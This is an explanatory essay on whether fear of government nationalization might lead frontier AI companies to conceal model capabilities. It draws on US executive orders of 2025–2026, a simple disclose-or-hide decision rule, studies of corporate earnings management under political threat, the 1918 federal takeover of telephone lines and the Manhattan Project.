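# Fear of nationalization as a motive for AI labs to hide capability

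## What a takeover would mean and when hiding would pay

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Private investors own nearly all of the industry. The US government wants the labs' models for defending and attacking computer networks, intelligence work and military planning. As this has become clear, officials and commentators have begun to argue about whether the state should take over some or all of the labs. Nationalization usually means that a state takes ownership of a company or its assets, with or without the owners' consent.

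A company has an obvious reason to hide how good its technology is if it expects to lose its business once officials find out. But it also has a reason to show them, because the government is a very large customer, and a firm that officials regard as vital can hope for contracts, favorable rules and help in a crisis. People who follow the industry disagree about which motive is stronger. The evidence is hard to interpret because executives rarely write down that they withheld something for fear of seizure, and the reason a lab gives for what it did often differs from the reason outsiders infer.

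### Degrees of state control

Governments have many ways to control a company without owning it. The lightest is a duty to report. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It obliged developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters, an early step toward state control in the account that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A bill before Congress would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) to make developers of the largest systems hand the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request.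 (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them has the model.)

Pre-release access, which comes next, lets the government use or test a model before the public can. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary version. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

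Priority contracts go a step further. They put the government's orders ahead of other customers', and the lab may have to set aside computing capacity for them. The next step is a say over releases, which lets officials delay, restrict or change a product. The United States has arguably reached this point without passing a law. In August, the administration finished the testing framework under the June order but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

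Government ownership ranges from equity stakes, such as the roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel that the government bought in 2025, to full ownership. Between the two is a national project, a single government-led effort to build advanced AI that absorbs or overrides the private labs. It would leave the companies little to decide even if they kept their shares.

This ranking is rough. A passive 5% stake with no votes takes less from a company than a veto over its next product, although it sounds more like nationalization. The ranking also leaves out price, and a government that buys a company at market value harms its shareholders much less than one that takes it for nothing.

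### Why soft nationalization may be likelier than seizure

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), written partly in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted a Manhattan Project for AI. Cheng and Katzke use "total nationalization" for full state ownership and control, and "soft nationalization" for a gradual build-up of control through contracts, rules, stakes and pressure. They list thirteen sets of policy levers. Mild ones include monitoring and resident inspectors, modeled on nuclear regulation. Stronger ones include licenses for large training runs and security clearances for researchers. Among the strongest are board seats, "golden shares" that carry a veto over major decisions, and a full buyout like that of the railroad company Conrail in 1976.

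Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to intervene more as AI becomes more important to security, because it treats military and technological superiority as a top priority. They argue that it will stop short of a takeover as long as lesser measures give it what it needs. American officials mostly believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI, and a takeover would remove the competitors and their incentives. The companies are also very large. When Cheng and Katzke wrote, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion. Taking only the AI division of such a company would be hard, since the division is tied into everything else the company sells. Shareholders and their allies would also fight any seizure in the courts and in Congress.

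Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Size protects Google DeepMind more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which are separate companies that a government could take over without breaking up a search engine business. How much the legal and political obstacles matter depends on how frightened officials are. If a president and Congress believed that one company was about to build something that would decide the balance of power, they would probably find the money and pass the laws. Cheng and Katzke allow for this. In one of their scenarios, set in 2035, a biotech startup accidentally discovers an AI technique that makes extremely lethal viruses easy to design. The government buys all its shares at their current valuation, moves the staff into a national agency and bans private research on the method.

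The argument that measures short of nationalization would suffice holds up best, even in a panic. Once officials control who may use a model, for what and from when, owning the company's shares would give the government little more than its profits and liabilities. Based on the events of 2026, the Cairo Review makes much the same forecast, expecting escalation in three stages: visibility, through reports and evaluations; conditional permission, with government approval for some deployments; and operational integration, with classified development and state direction of computing capacity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis strikes.

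The term "soft nationalization" can be applied too broadly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases as forms of nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By that standard, most of the American defense industry was nationalized long ago. A single reporting rule or contract is ordinary government business, so the term is more useful for a build-up of such measures that lets officials overrule the company on things it cares about.

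If the government takes control gradually, no single step harms a lab enough to justify much deception. But each step lets officials see more of the next model, so a lab that fears the last step might want to resist the first.

### Whom a lab can hide from, and how

A lab has at least three audiences: the government, its rivals and the public. It cannot keep them fully apart, because anything that becomes public reaches rivals and officials the same day. Only confidential disclosure to the government can stay limited to one audience, and the June 2026 order provides for it, with terms on nondisclosure, insider risk and the protection of intellectual property. A lab may also deal differently with different parts of the government. It might brief the NSA but not Congress, or give a model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier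 models, while arguing with the Pentagon about a contract.

A lab can conceal a capability in several ways. It can stay silent and keep the model for its own staff, or wait until fall to announce what it knew in the spring. It can also understate the capability, for instance by describing a large jump as routine progress, or publish a document with the important passages blacked out. As long as pre-release access remains voluntary, silence toward the government is generally lawful, but a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. A cautious company would therefore choose silence or delay. Companies also do both for ordinary commercial reasons, which makes the motive hard to infer.

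### Reasons to conceal, to advertise and to tell only some

The best argument for concealment is that alarm about capability drives takeovers, and officials cannot act on a capability they don't know about. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington toward the later stages of control. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology or autonomous research, especially if the lab itself admits that general release would be unsafe. The Review adds that lab leaders who describe their work as decisive for civilization strengthen the case for state authority over it. A lab that forgoes a contract by hiding a model can bid for the next one, but a lab that loses its independence is unlikely to get it back. Staff can also still use the hidden model to help build its successor.

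But the second development on the same list is loss of visibility, meaning that regulators learn too late about a training run or a jump in capability. Hiding may therefore bring on the takeover it was meant to prevent. Hiding is also difficult, because thousands of people work at these companies and most labs rent computers from cloud providers that have their own relationships with governments. In the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards.

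The case for advertising capability assumes that the government rewards what it values. In the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that investors would take a government stake in OpenAI as a sign that Washington backed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. They would expect contracts to follow, and the planned sale of shares to the public would make more sense. Mallaby believed this partly because he thought OpenAI was short of money. A lab may fear bankruptcy more than it fears the state, and such a lab gains nothing by looking weak. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a takeover if the labs fail commercially. Hiding a good model would make that failure more likely.

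A lab that makes itself indispensable by advertising its capability gives its customer a reason to control it as well as protect it. A military that depends on a model will want guaranteed access and the power to override the vendor, which is the third development on The Cairo Review's list. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, which no lab can do much about.

Selective disclosure means telling one audience, usually the government, what the lab keeps from others, such as rivals or the public. In theory it looks like the best of the three options, because officials can still see what the lab has and have less cause for alarm, while competitors learn nothing. It was in use by the summer of 2026. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House and the companies were working on safety measures in secret, while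 lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" and companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts.

As those attacks suggest, legislators and voters who learn that a few executives and officials settled matters privately may trust both groups less, and legislators may write harsher rules later. The arrangement also depends on the discretion of the officials who hear the secret. A lab that briefs the executive branch gives it the lab's best information about what the lab has to lose, and the officials it briefs, or their successors after an election, may decide they want more than a briefing.

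### A decision rule

A small calculation brings these arguments together. Suppose that a lab has a new capability and must either disclose it to the government or hide it. The chance of a takeover is pD if the lab discloses and pH if it hides. L is the owners' loss from a takeover after any compensation. B is the value of what the lab gives up by hiding, which includes contracts, goodwill, and sales of any product that would reveal the capability. q is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and S is the lab's loss if that happens.

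Disclosure has an expected cost of pD × L, less the benefit B. Hiding has an expected cost of pH × L plus q × S. Hiding is therefore the cheaper course when

(pD − pH) × L > B + q × S.

The left side is what hiding saves by making a takeover less likely, and the right side is what hiding costs. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule behaves. Let L be $300 billion, pH 2%, B $10 billion, q 30% and S $50 billion. Hiding then costs $10 billion plus 30% of $50 billion, or $25 billion.

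| Illustrative case | What hiding saves | What hiding costs | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| pD 6%, L $300bn | 4% × $300bn = $12bn | $25bn | Disclose |
| pD 10.3%, L $300bn | 8.3% × $300bn ≈ $25bn | $25bn | Break-even |
| pD 20%, L $300bn | 18% × $300bn = $54bn | $25bn | Hide |
| pD 18.7%, L $150bn | 16.7% × $150bn ≈ $25bn | $25bn | Break-even |

With these figures, a lab should hide only if it believes that disclosure carries more than about a one-in-ten chance of a takeover. The last row shows that if the government promised enough compensation to halve the owners' loss, the break-even would rise from about 10.3% to about 18.7%. A government can therefore encourage candor by credibly promising fair payment, while talk of confiscation has the opposite effect. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to nationalize the AI companies and give their owners "$20 and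 bus fare". The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so owners need not expect those terms. But the more seriously an executive takes them, the larger L becomes and the better hiding looks. L also includes losses that money can't cover, since a founder who wants above all to decide how advanced AI turns out would lose that control in a takeover regardless of compensation.

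By the same rule, a lab would be unlikely to hide capability just to escape the lighter forms of control. Suppose a 30-day wait for government testing costs it $2 billion in sales (another invented figure). Even if disclosure made the wait certain and hiding ruled it out, hiding would save the lab $2 billion and cost it $25 billion.

The example favors hiding too much by setting the overall chance of a takeover under hiding at only 2%. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the chance of a takeover after discovery can be at most 6.7%, because 30% of 6.7% is 2%. When pD is 20%, this means officials who caught a lab deceiving them would be a third as likely to seize it as officials whom the lab had told openly, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that a takeover happens only if the concealment is discovered. With pD at 20%, hiding then stops being worthwhile once the chance of seizure after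 discovery exceeds about 39%. The whole case for hiding depends on whether an angry government would go that far, and no lab can know that in advance.

The formal penalties for concealment are small so far. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, and at that minimum, a lab would take about 137 years to accumulate $50 billion in fines. The bill's ban on deploying any system whose developer has not complied would hurt far more. The gap between pD and pH depends on the competition. If three companies have similar models and one hides, officials learn from the other two what the technology can do, and a takeover of the industry would probably include the one that hid. Hiding helps a lab most when it is well ahead of everyone else, but such a lab also gives up the most by not selling.

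### Telling fear of takeover from fear of rivals

Labs seldom state their motives for hiding a capability, so the useful evidence is what they told the government and when. A lab that fears a takeover has reason to hide the capability from the government, while a lab that fears its rivals has reason to hide it from everyone else but can still tell officials who will keep the secret. Both motives are reasons to keep the public from knowing, because officials read the news too, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence of which motive a lab had.

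The test can rule out concealment more easily than it can show that fear of a takeover caused it. If a lab briefed the NSA on a capability months before anyone else heard, it did not conceal that capability from the state. Its executives may still have feared a takeover a great deal but judged that hiding the capability was too likely to be discovered. If officials learned late, fear of seizure is only one explanation. The lab may have been protecting a contract negotiation or avoiding legal liability, or it may not yet have understood what its model could do. Partial disclosure is even harder to interpret, because telling the government that a model exists while playing down how good it is looks much like candor to outsiders.

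### Alternatives to hiding

A lab that fears state control can also try to change government policy. Lobbying is the cheapest way to do this, and in 2026 the terms of the executive order on AI moved in the industry's favor. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners got it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. President Trump abandoned that draft, Tom's Hardware reported, and the order he signed in June allowed 30 days. Lobbying may not have caused the cut, but a company that can hope for such results has less need to hide capability. It also has allies who oppose state control on principle. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)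 places the current proposals in a long line of calls to put new technologies under central management.

Companies can also offer to police themselves. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its contents as internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making the same steps law later.

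Litigation is a stronger defense against seizure than against softer pressure. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, points out in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that under existing precedent a president needs approval from Congress to seize a private company, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have permitted it have lapsed. A court can stop a seizure, but it is much less able to make an agency buy from a company or to make officials friendly. Congress could also pass a new law allowing seizure, so litigation is more likely to delay a takeover than to prevent one permanently.

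A lab could also concede a little ownership. Kalash suggests that a public stake of 1, 2 or 5% could serve as "political insurance", cheaper than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. It would let the company say that citizens share in its gains. He acknowledges that a government that owns shares in a company may regulate it less strictly, so he proposes a passive stake held in a separate public fund, without special powers over what the models do. The worry for the lab is whether the stake would stay passive.

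The remaining option is emigration, but Redwood Research argues that the executive branch could stop a frontier lab from leaving the United States, and probably would. To escape American leverage, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. The president has two powers to prevent this that don't require a vote in Congress. He controls chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations, and carrying a company's own chips abroad counts as an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets him block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, once he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad.

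A lab seems to have no hope of leaving the United States in secret. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier lab would need millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know the plan. A lab could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but it would lose most of its computing power, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google keep almost all their AI data centers in the United States. The US government could press chipmakers not to supply replacements, and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in America would have to refuse the company as a customer. If a very capable model then appeared abroad without a long training run, investigators would suspect that the company had taken the weights illegally.

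Two points weaken the argument. Redwood Research found no good figures on where each lab's computing power is, and the Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about chip exports. There is a persuasive reply to the second point, since selling chips abroad earns money for American companies and losing a frontier lab would earn them very little. Individual researchers could still leave with their savings and what they remember, but Redwood Research doubts that this would be enough to compete with the labs they left.

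If this is right, the threat to relocate, which AI companies have used before to fend off regulation, is mostly a bluff, and officials can treat it as one. If so, the government would also find it much easier to keep a lab in the country than to nationalize it. Redwood Research expects labs to lose the ability to leave some time before any nationalization, if either happens.

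## How companies in other industries have reacted to the threat of takeover

For decades, companies in older industries have had to decide whether to hide their success from governments, and economists have studied what they did. Most of these studies look at profit. Listed companies must report profit on a schedule and in a standard form, so researchers can compare a company's figures before, during and after a political threat.

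### The political-cost hypothesis

Much of this research starts from the political-cost hypothesis, which holds that visible success invites taxes, regulation or seizure, so companies exposed to those losses report less success. *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1978) gave the hypothesis its best-known form. Politicians can win votes by attacking large profits, and few voters check how those profits were calculated. A high reported profit may therefore hurt a big company even if an accounting rule produced it. Small companies have less to worry about because politicians gain little by attacking a company that voters don't know.

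Watts and Zimmerman tested this on a proposal to adjust company accounts for inflation, which would have raised reported earnings at some companies and lowered them at others. They predicted that large companies facing lower reported earnings would support the proposal, even though it would make their results look worse. The letters that companies sent to the US accounting standards board fitted the prediction. These letters were public lobbying, though, and involved no concealment. Size is also a crude measure of political exposure, because large companies differ from small ones in many other ways.

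### Understating profit within the rules

A company can lower its reported profit without lying because accounts depend on estimates. Accountants record a sale when the company earns it and a cost when the company incurs it, regardless of when the cash moves. Accruals are the entries that make up the difference between profit and cash flow. To calculate them, managers must estimate how many customers will fail to pay, how much value unsold stock has lost and how long a machine will last.

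Suppose a company buys a plant for $100 million and earns $30 million a year before deducting for wear. If its managers expect the plant to last 20 years, they deduct $5 million a year and report a profit of $25 million. If they expect it to last ten, they deduct $10 million and report $20 million. Both estimates may be defensible, and the company is equally rich either way. But under the ten-year estimate, the company has nothing left to deduct after ten years, and its reported profit rises to $30 million. Accruals like these mostly postpone reported profit, so they suit a company whose political problem is temporary.

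In *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, Jones (1991) tested whether American companies understated their profits when seeking protection from foreign competitors. The US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have injured an industry, and low profits strengthen the case for tariffs or quotas. Jones studied 23 companies in five industries, including cars, steel and footwear. She estimated each company's normal accruals from the change in its sales and the size of its plant, and attributed the rest to managers' discretion. In the year the commission completed its investigation, accruals reduced profits by more than she had estimated.

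However, the method is unreliable for companies with extreme results, and companies that ask for import relief are often doing badly. A struggling shoemaker may write off unsold shoes simply because nobody wants them. Some of what looks like manipulation in Jones's sample may therefore be the result of ordinary financial trouble.

The companies Jones studied also wanted something from the government, and they hoped to get it by looking weak, whereas AI labs seek protection by looking strong. They differ because the trade commission helps industries that imports have hurt, while the Pentagon wants the supplier whose product works best. Jones's result is therefore weak evidence that fear of takeover makes companies hide success, and better evidence that they adjust their reports to suit whoever will act on them. A lab that followed the same logic might boast when bidding for a defense contract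 and sound modest at a hearing on licensing, as long as the two audiences didn't compare what it told them.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, gasoline prices jumped and politicians accused oil companies of profiting from war, which gave the companies reason to fear reporting high profits. *Political costs and earnings management of oil companies* (Han and Wang, 1998) found that oil companies expecting to gain from the crisis used accruals to reduce their reported quarterly earnings. During the crisis, oil companies also delayed good earnings news, which companies usually publish early. The delay is closer than the accruals to what an AI lab afraid of nationalization might do, because a lab can easily postpone announcing a strong model but has no financial accounts of its capability to adjust.

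It is hard to know how much profit the industry played down. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Depressed R&M, Bullish Upstream Mark 19.3% Rise in OGJ Group*, third-quarter profits at 22 large US oil companies rose only 19.3% from a year earlier, to $5.5 billion, although some companies' quarterly earnings increased a hundredfold. The overall rise was small mainly because refineries could not pass on the higher cost of crude oil, so a good part of the weakness was real and not the result of companies playing down their profits.

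A later episode also casts some doubt on the political explanation. When oil prices rose during the Arab Spring, American oil and gas producers again made accruals that reduced their reported profits, but relatively small companies accounted for the pattern. By Watts and Zimmerman's logic, those companies had the least to fear. They may have been saving some profit to report in a worse year.

### Where governments do seize companies

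The American companies in these studies had more reason to worry about tariffs, taxes and price controls than about losing their businesses. The best evidence on outright seizure comes from oil companies abroad. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations around the world between 1960 and 2002 and found them more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. They argue that governments sometimes nationalize even when a deal would leave more for both sides to share, because the government can't make a binding promise not to seize the company and the company can't make one to pay high taxes in good years.

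Durnev and Guriev (2008), in *The Resource Curse*, studied whether companies respond to the threat of takeover by becoming less transparent. Their leading example is Yukos, once Russia's largest oil company. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, disclosed his stake and brought foreigners onto the board, and the company's market value rose fifteenfold in less than four years. The state then seized Yukos and imprisoned Khodorkovsky, officially for tax fraud. His political ambitions probably mattered at least as much as the company's openness. But investors came to see transparency as a risk, and after the attack on Yukos, shares in other Russian companies fell further if the company was more transparent.

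Durnev and Guriev's model includes an important cost of hiding, which is that a company needing outside money has to persuade investors that it is worth funding. The government is assumed to learn whatever investors learn. Let π be the company's profit, I the money it must raise, C the cost of proving its profit to outsiders, and P the ease with which the government can take profits. If the company discloses, the government takes a share Pπ of its profit, and the original owners keep

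π − C − Pπ² − I.

If the company hides, investors and officials both assume that it earns m, the average profit of all the companies that hide. The owners then keep

π − Pmπ − πI/m.

The last term is the cost to a good company of hiding. Investors who cannot tell that it is good will pay only what they would for an average company, so its owners must give up more shares to raise the same money. In the model, the most profitable companies therefore disclose and the least profitable hide.

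The share of companies that hide their profits depends on how much money they need to raise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies' profits are spread evenly between $100 million and $200 million, proof costs $5 million, and the government takes 5% of a company's profit for every $100 million it thinks the company earns. If every company must raise $90 million, about 13% of them hide. If the government takes four times as large a share, that rises only to about 17%. But if every company needs just $60 million, about 21% hide when the government takes the smaller share, and all of them hide when it takes the larger one.

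To test the theory, Durnev and Guriev began with data on almost 30,000 companies in 51 countries from 1990 to 2005. They left the United States out of the main tests because they had used American companies to measure how much each industry's value depended on the oil price. Their opacity index combined erratic accruals, trading patterns that suggested some investors knew more than others, and share prices that moved with the whole market instead of with news about the company. They then compared industries within the same country so that they would not mistake secrecy common to the whole country for a response to the threat of takeover.

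Companies in industries that depended on high oil prices were more opaque where governments were more predatory, especially when oil was expensive. Durnev and Guriev estimated that in Venezuela, the gap in opacity between oil and gas companies and agricultural ones was 61% of the sample's average opacity, compared with 2% in Norway. Opacity in the oil-dependent industries also rose in election years when power moved from the right to the left, so companies may have reacted to what a new government might do before it acted.

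The 61% figure is uncertain because the estimate behind it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the corresponding estimate disappeared when Durnev and Guriev measured autocracy instead of predation. The result was much clearer for erratic accruals alone than for the combined index. Their later version, *Resource Curse*, covered more than 16,000 companies in 84 countries and again found that companies prone to expropriation were less transparent where property rights were insecure. This second finding makes the direction of the effect fairly believable, but the size remains in doubt.

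*What Impedes Oil and Gas Companies' Transparency?*, by Healy, Kuppuswamy and Serafeim, measured disclosure more directly and also found that oil and gas companies reported less about their business in countries that were more corrupt or had nationalized more often in the past. They also reported less where fewer oil companies operated, which fits the earlier point that hiding does little for a company if its competitors show officials what the industry can do.

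Companies outside the oil industry can also attract trouble from officials by disclosing their finances. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dark Side of Corporate Transparency in Developing Countries* (2017) describes a study of private companies in which those with audited accounts faced more obstacles from corruption. How much transparency hurt them depended on the quality of a country's institutions. However, companies that pay for audits may be bigger or richer, which could attract corrupt officials whether or not anyone reads the accounts.

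Companies under political threat can change what they own as well as what they report. *Sheltering Corporate Assets from Political Extraction* (Caprio, Faccio and McConnell, 2013) compared companies in 109 countries. Where corruption was worse, companies kept a smaller share of their assets in cash and other liquid forms, and put more into buildings, equipment, inventory and dividends. An official can demand cash more easily than part of a factory. This is a correlation, and companies in corrupt countries may hold little cash for other reasons.

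Evidence from the United States suggests the opposite. In 2016 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of bribery in *McDonnell v. United States*, making it harder to prosecute officials who took gifts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How a Supreme Court Anti-Bribery Decision Helped Create a Corporate Protection Racket* (2023) reports that the companies most affected then held more cash, presumably to buy political protection. This is a better test than comparing countries, because the companies had chosen where to put their headquarters before the law suddenly changed. The purpose of the cash is a guess, but if it is right, American companies that officials can pressure may prefer buying political protection to hiding their money.

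### The telephone takeover of 1918–1919

The US government has taken over a leading technology business before. In 1918 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the country's largest telephone network. Its president, Theodore Vail, had good reason to fear losing it, because Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had long wanted the Post Office to own the telephone and telegraph lines, as post offices did in much of Europe.

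AT&T could hardly have hidden what it had. Its telephones were in homes and offices across the country, and regulators already collected its accounts. Its president, Theodore Vail, had for years accepted regulation while arguing against public ownership. In 1913 AT&T settled a dispute with the Justice Department by agreeing to sell its stake in Western Union, the telegraph company, and to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines.

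In July 1918 Congress authorized President Wilson to take control of the telephone and telegraph systems for the duration of the war, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson took charge of them on August 1. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, cooperated and bargained over terms, and the company's managers went on running the network. In a contract signed that October, the government agreed to pay the Bell companies' interest and their dividends at existing rates. AT&T kept its usual fee of 4.5% of the local Bell companies' revenue, and the contract allowed 5.72% of the value of the plant each year for wear and obsolescence.

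Burleson introduced a charge for connecting new telephones in September 1918 and raised long-distance rates by about 20% in January 1919. State regulators objected that he had no authority over calls within their borders, but the Supreme Court ruled for the federal government in June. By then higher bills and a strike by telephone operators in New England had made government control unpopular. Congress returned the lines to their owners at the end of July 1919 and let the new rates stay in force for up to four more months. AT&T got its business back along with price increases that state regulators might well have refused.

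Clarence Mackay, who ran a competing telegraph and cable business, sued the government over the seizure of his cables. He lost, and in 1919 Burleson removed him from the management of his telegraph company. Cooperation clearly worked out better for Vail, but two businesses are a small sample.

AT&T's experience supports the earlier argument that fair compensation removes much of the reason to hide capability. Its dividends were covered and its managers stayed in place, so the company had little to lose from a short period of government control. But this case doesn't show what AT&T would have done if it had had something it could hide. Burleson also mainly wanted the existing service to continue, whereas a government that took over an AI lab might want to decide what the lab built next. And a company can't count on getting its property back after a war, as the government's long control of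 atomic energy showed.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

A listed company must publish its profit, so if it wants to hide how much it makes, often the most it can do is understate the figure. No accounting standard requires a lab to publish how capable its best model is, so a lab can often say nothing about a model it has not released. After release, hiding capability is much harder than hiding profit is for an oil company with a complicated balance sheet, because customers use the model, outsiders test it, and employees who move to other companies know roughly what their old employer could do.

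Hiding a capability also costs more than hiding profits. A company that increases its allowance for bad debts gives up almost nothing, which may explain why American companies understate their profits even when the political threat is fairly mild. A lab that holds back a strong model gives up sales. Holding back would make sense only if the lab were much more frightened than the oil companies of 1990, or if it wanted to keep the model for its own research anyway.

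Expropriation risk in the cross-country studies is often far above the American level. If the estimates for Norway are a better guide than those for Venezuela, fear of seizure should have almost no effect on what a US lab discloses. This is the best reason to doubt that the pattern applies to US labs. But these figures describe whole countries over 16 years, including industries such as agriculture that American politicians rarely talk about taking over. Given the public proposals to nationalize AI companies, a lab's executives may reasonably think their own risk is higher than a national average suggests.

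Durnev and Guriev's model gives another reason to expect openness from labs. In the model, high-technology industries that depend on people's skills are hard to expropriate because the government cannot own the staff. Anyone who took over a lab would find it hard to build the next AI model if the researchers left. That protection is partial, since officials could seize the current AI model's weights and keep using them without the researchers.

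Labs also need a great deal of outside money, and in the model a strong company that needs money discloses its strength. But the model assumes that the government sees everything investors see. A privately owned lab can show an unreleased AI system to a few large investors under a confidentiality agreement and publish nothing, so it could raise money without officials learning how good the system was. Selling shares to the public, as OpenAI was planning to do, would make that harder, because a company has to tell the whole market anything it wants new shareholders to know.

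## The Manhattan Project comparison and proposals for a US AGI project

People who expect the US government to take charge of AI often compare it with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Several of them have proposed a similar effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. The comparison should worry a frontier lab, because the government kept control of atomic energy long after the war. If officials treated AI the same way, a lab that showed them a breakthrough might lose the business it had built on that breakthrough.

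### What the physicists hid, and from whom

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, tried to keep nuclear research from Germany. German chemists had just split the uranium atom. Szilard realized that if each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits, the resulting chain reaction could power a bomb. He asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish their measurements of those neutrons. Enrico Fermi agreed reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results, and the Americans then released their own. In April the Paris group estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. Within days, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

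Secrecy worked better after war broke out. In 1940 Fermi held back a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbed few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, since pure graphite was also expensive. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded from this that the United States was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

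Szilard was much more open with the US government. He helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, and an economist acquainted with Roosevelt delivered it in October 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials. When progress stalled, Szilard used the threat of publication to hurry officials. Einstein wrote again in March 1940 that Szilard's paper on producing a chain reaction would be published unless someone withheld it.

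Szilard disclosed selectively because he feared Germany and wanted Washington to take charge, a motive that is unusually well documented. He had no company at stake, but he lost his influence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, distrusted him so much that he drafted a request to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, which the secretary of war refused to sign. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman over the use of the bomb against Japan, but the petition did not reach him in time.

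The Army took over the bomb project in the summer of 1942, almost three years after Einstein's first letter. Officials committed to building a bomb only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that it was feasible soon enough to affect the war. If AI follows the same pattern, a lab can warn officials for years about what its technology might do someday without much risk of nationalization, but showing them a model that already does it is riskier.

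### DuPont's one-dollar contract

In late 1942 Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run the plants that would make plutonium for bombs. DuPont's executives were reluctant because the company knew little about nuclear physics and the work was dangerous. Critics had also called the company a merchant of death, and in the 1930s a Senate committee had publicized its profits from selling explosives in the First World War.

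DuPont agreed to terms that gave critics little to attack. The government covered its costs and accident liability and paid it a fee of one dollar. The company gave up any patents from the work and planned to leave the field after the war, which it did in 1946. In his memoir, Groves recalled that government auditors asked for 33 cents of the fee back because the contract had ended early.

DuPont faced the political costs that Watts and Zimmerman later described, and responded by forgoing the profit instead of hiding it. It could do this because it had many other products to sell. A lab that gave up the profits from its best models would have few other sources of profit. DuPont also had nothing to conceal from officials, who knew more about plutonium than it did. The government did most of the hiding. Congress funded the project for more than a year before a few of its leaders learned what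 the money was for.

### The government's monopoly on atomic energy

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies such as General Electric ran some of those plants as contractors. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon, and inventors who already held such patents lost them but were compensated. Anyone who made a discovery useful for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material had 60 days to report it to the commission, unless they applied for a patent instead. Information on these subjects was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government.

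Under such a law, an AI company that made a discovery would have to either report it and lose control of it or hide it and break the law. Congress could impose these terms cheaply in 1946 because the country had hardly any private nuclear industry to buy out.

Congress loosened the monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 because it wanted nuclear power stations and thought private companies would build them faster. Companies could now own reactors if they had a license, but the government still owned the fuel until 1964. Companies therefore had to wait eight years to own reactors and eighteen to own the fuel, whereas AT&T got its telephone lines back after a year.

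### Where AI differs

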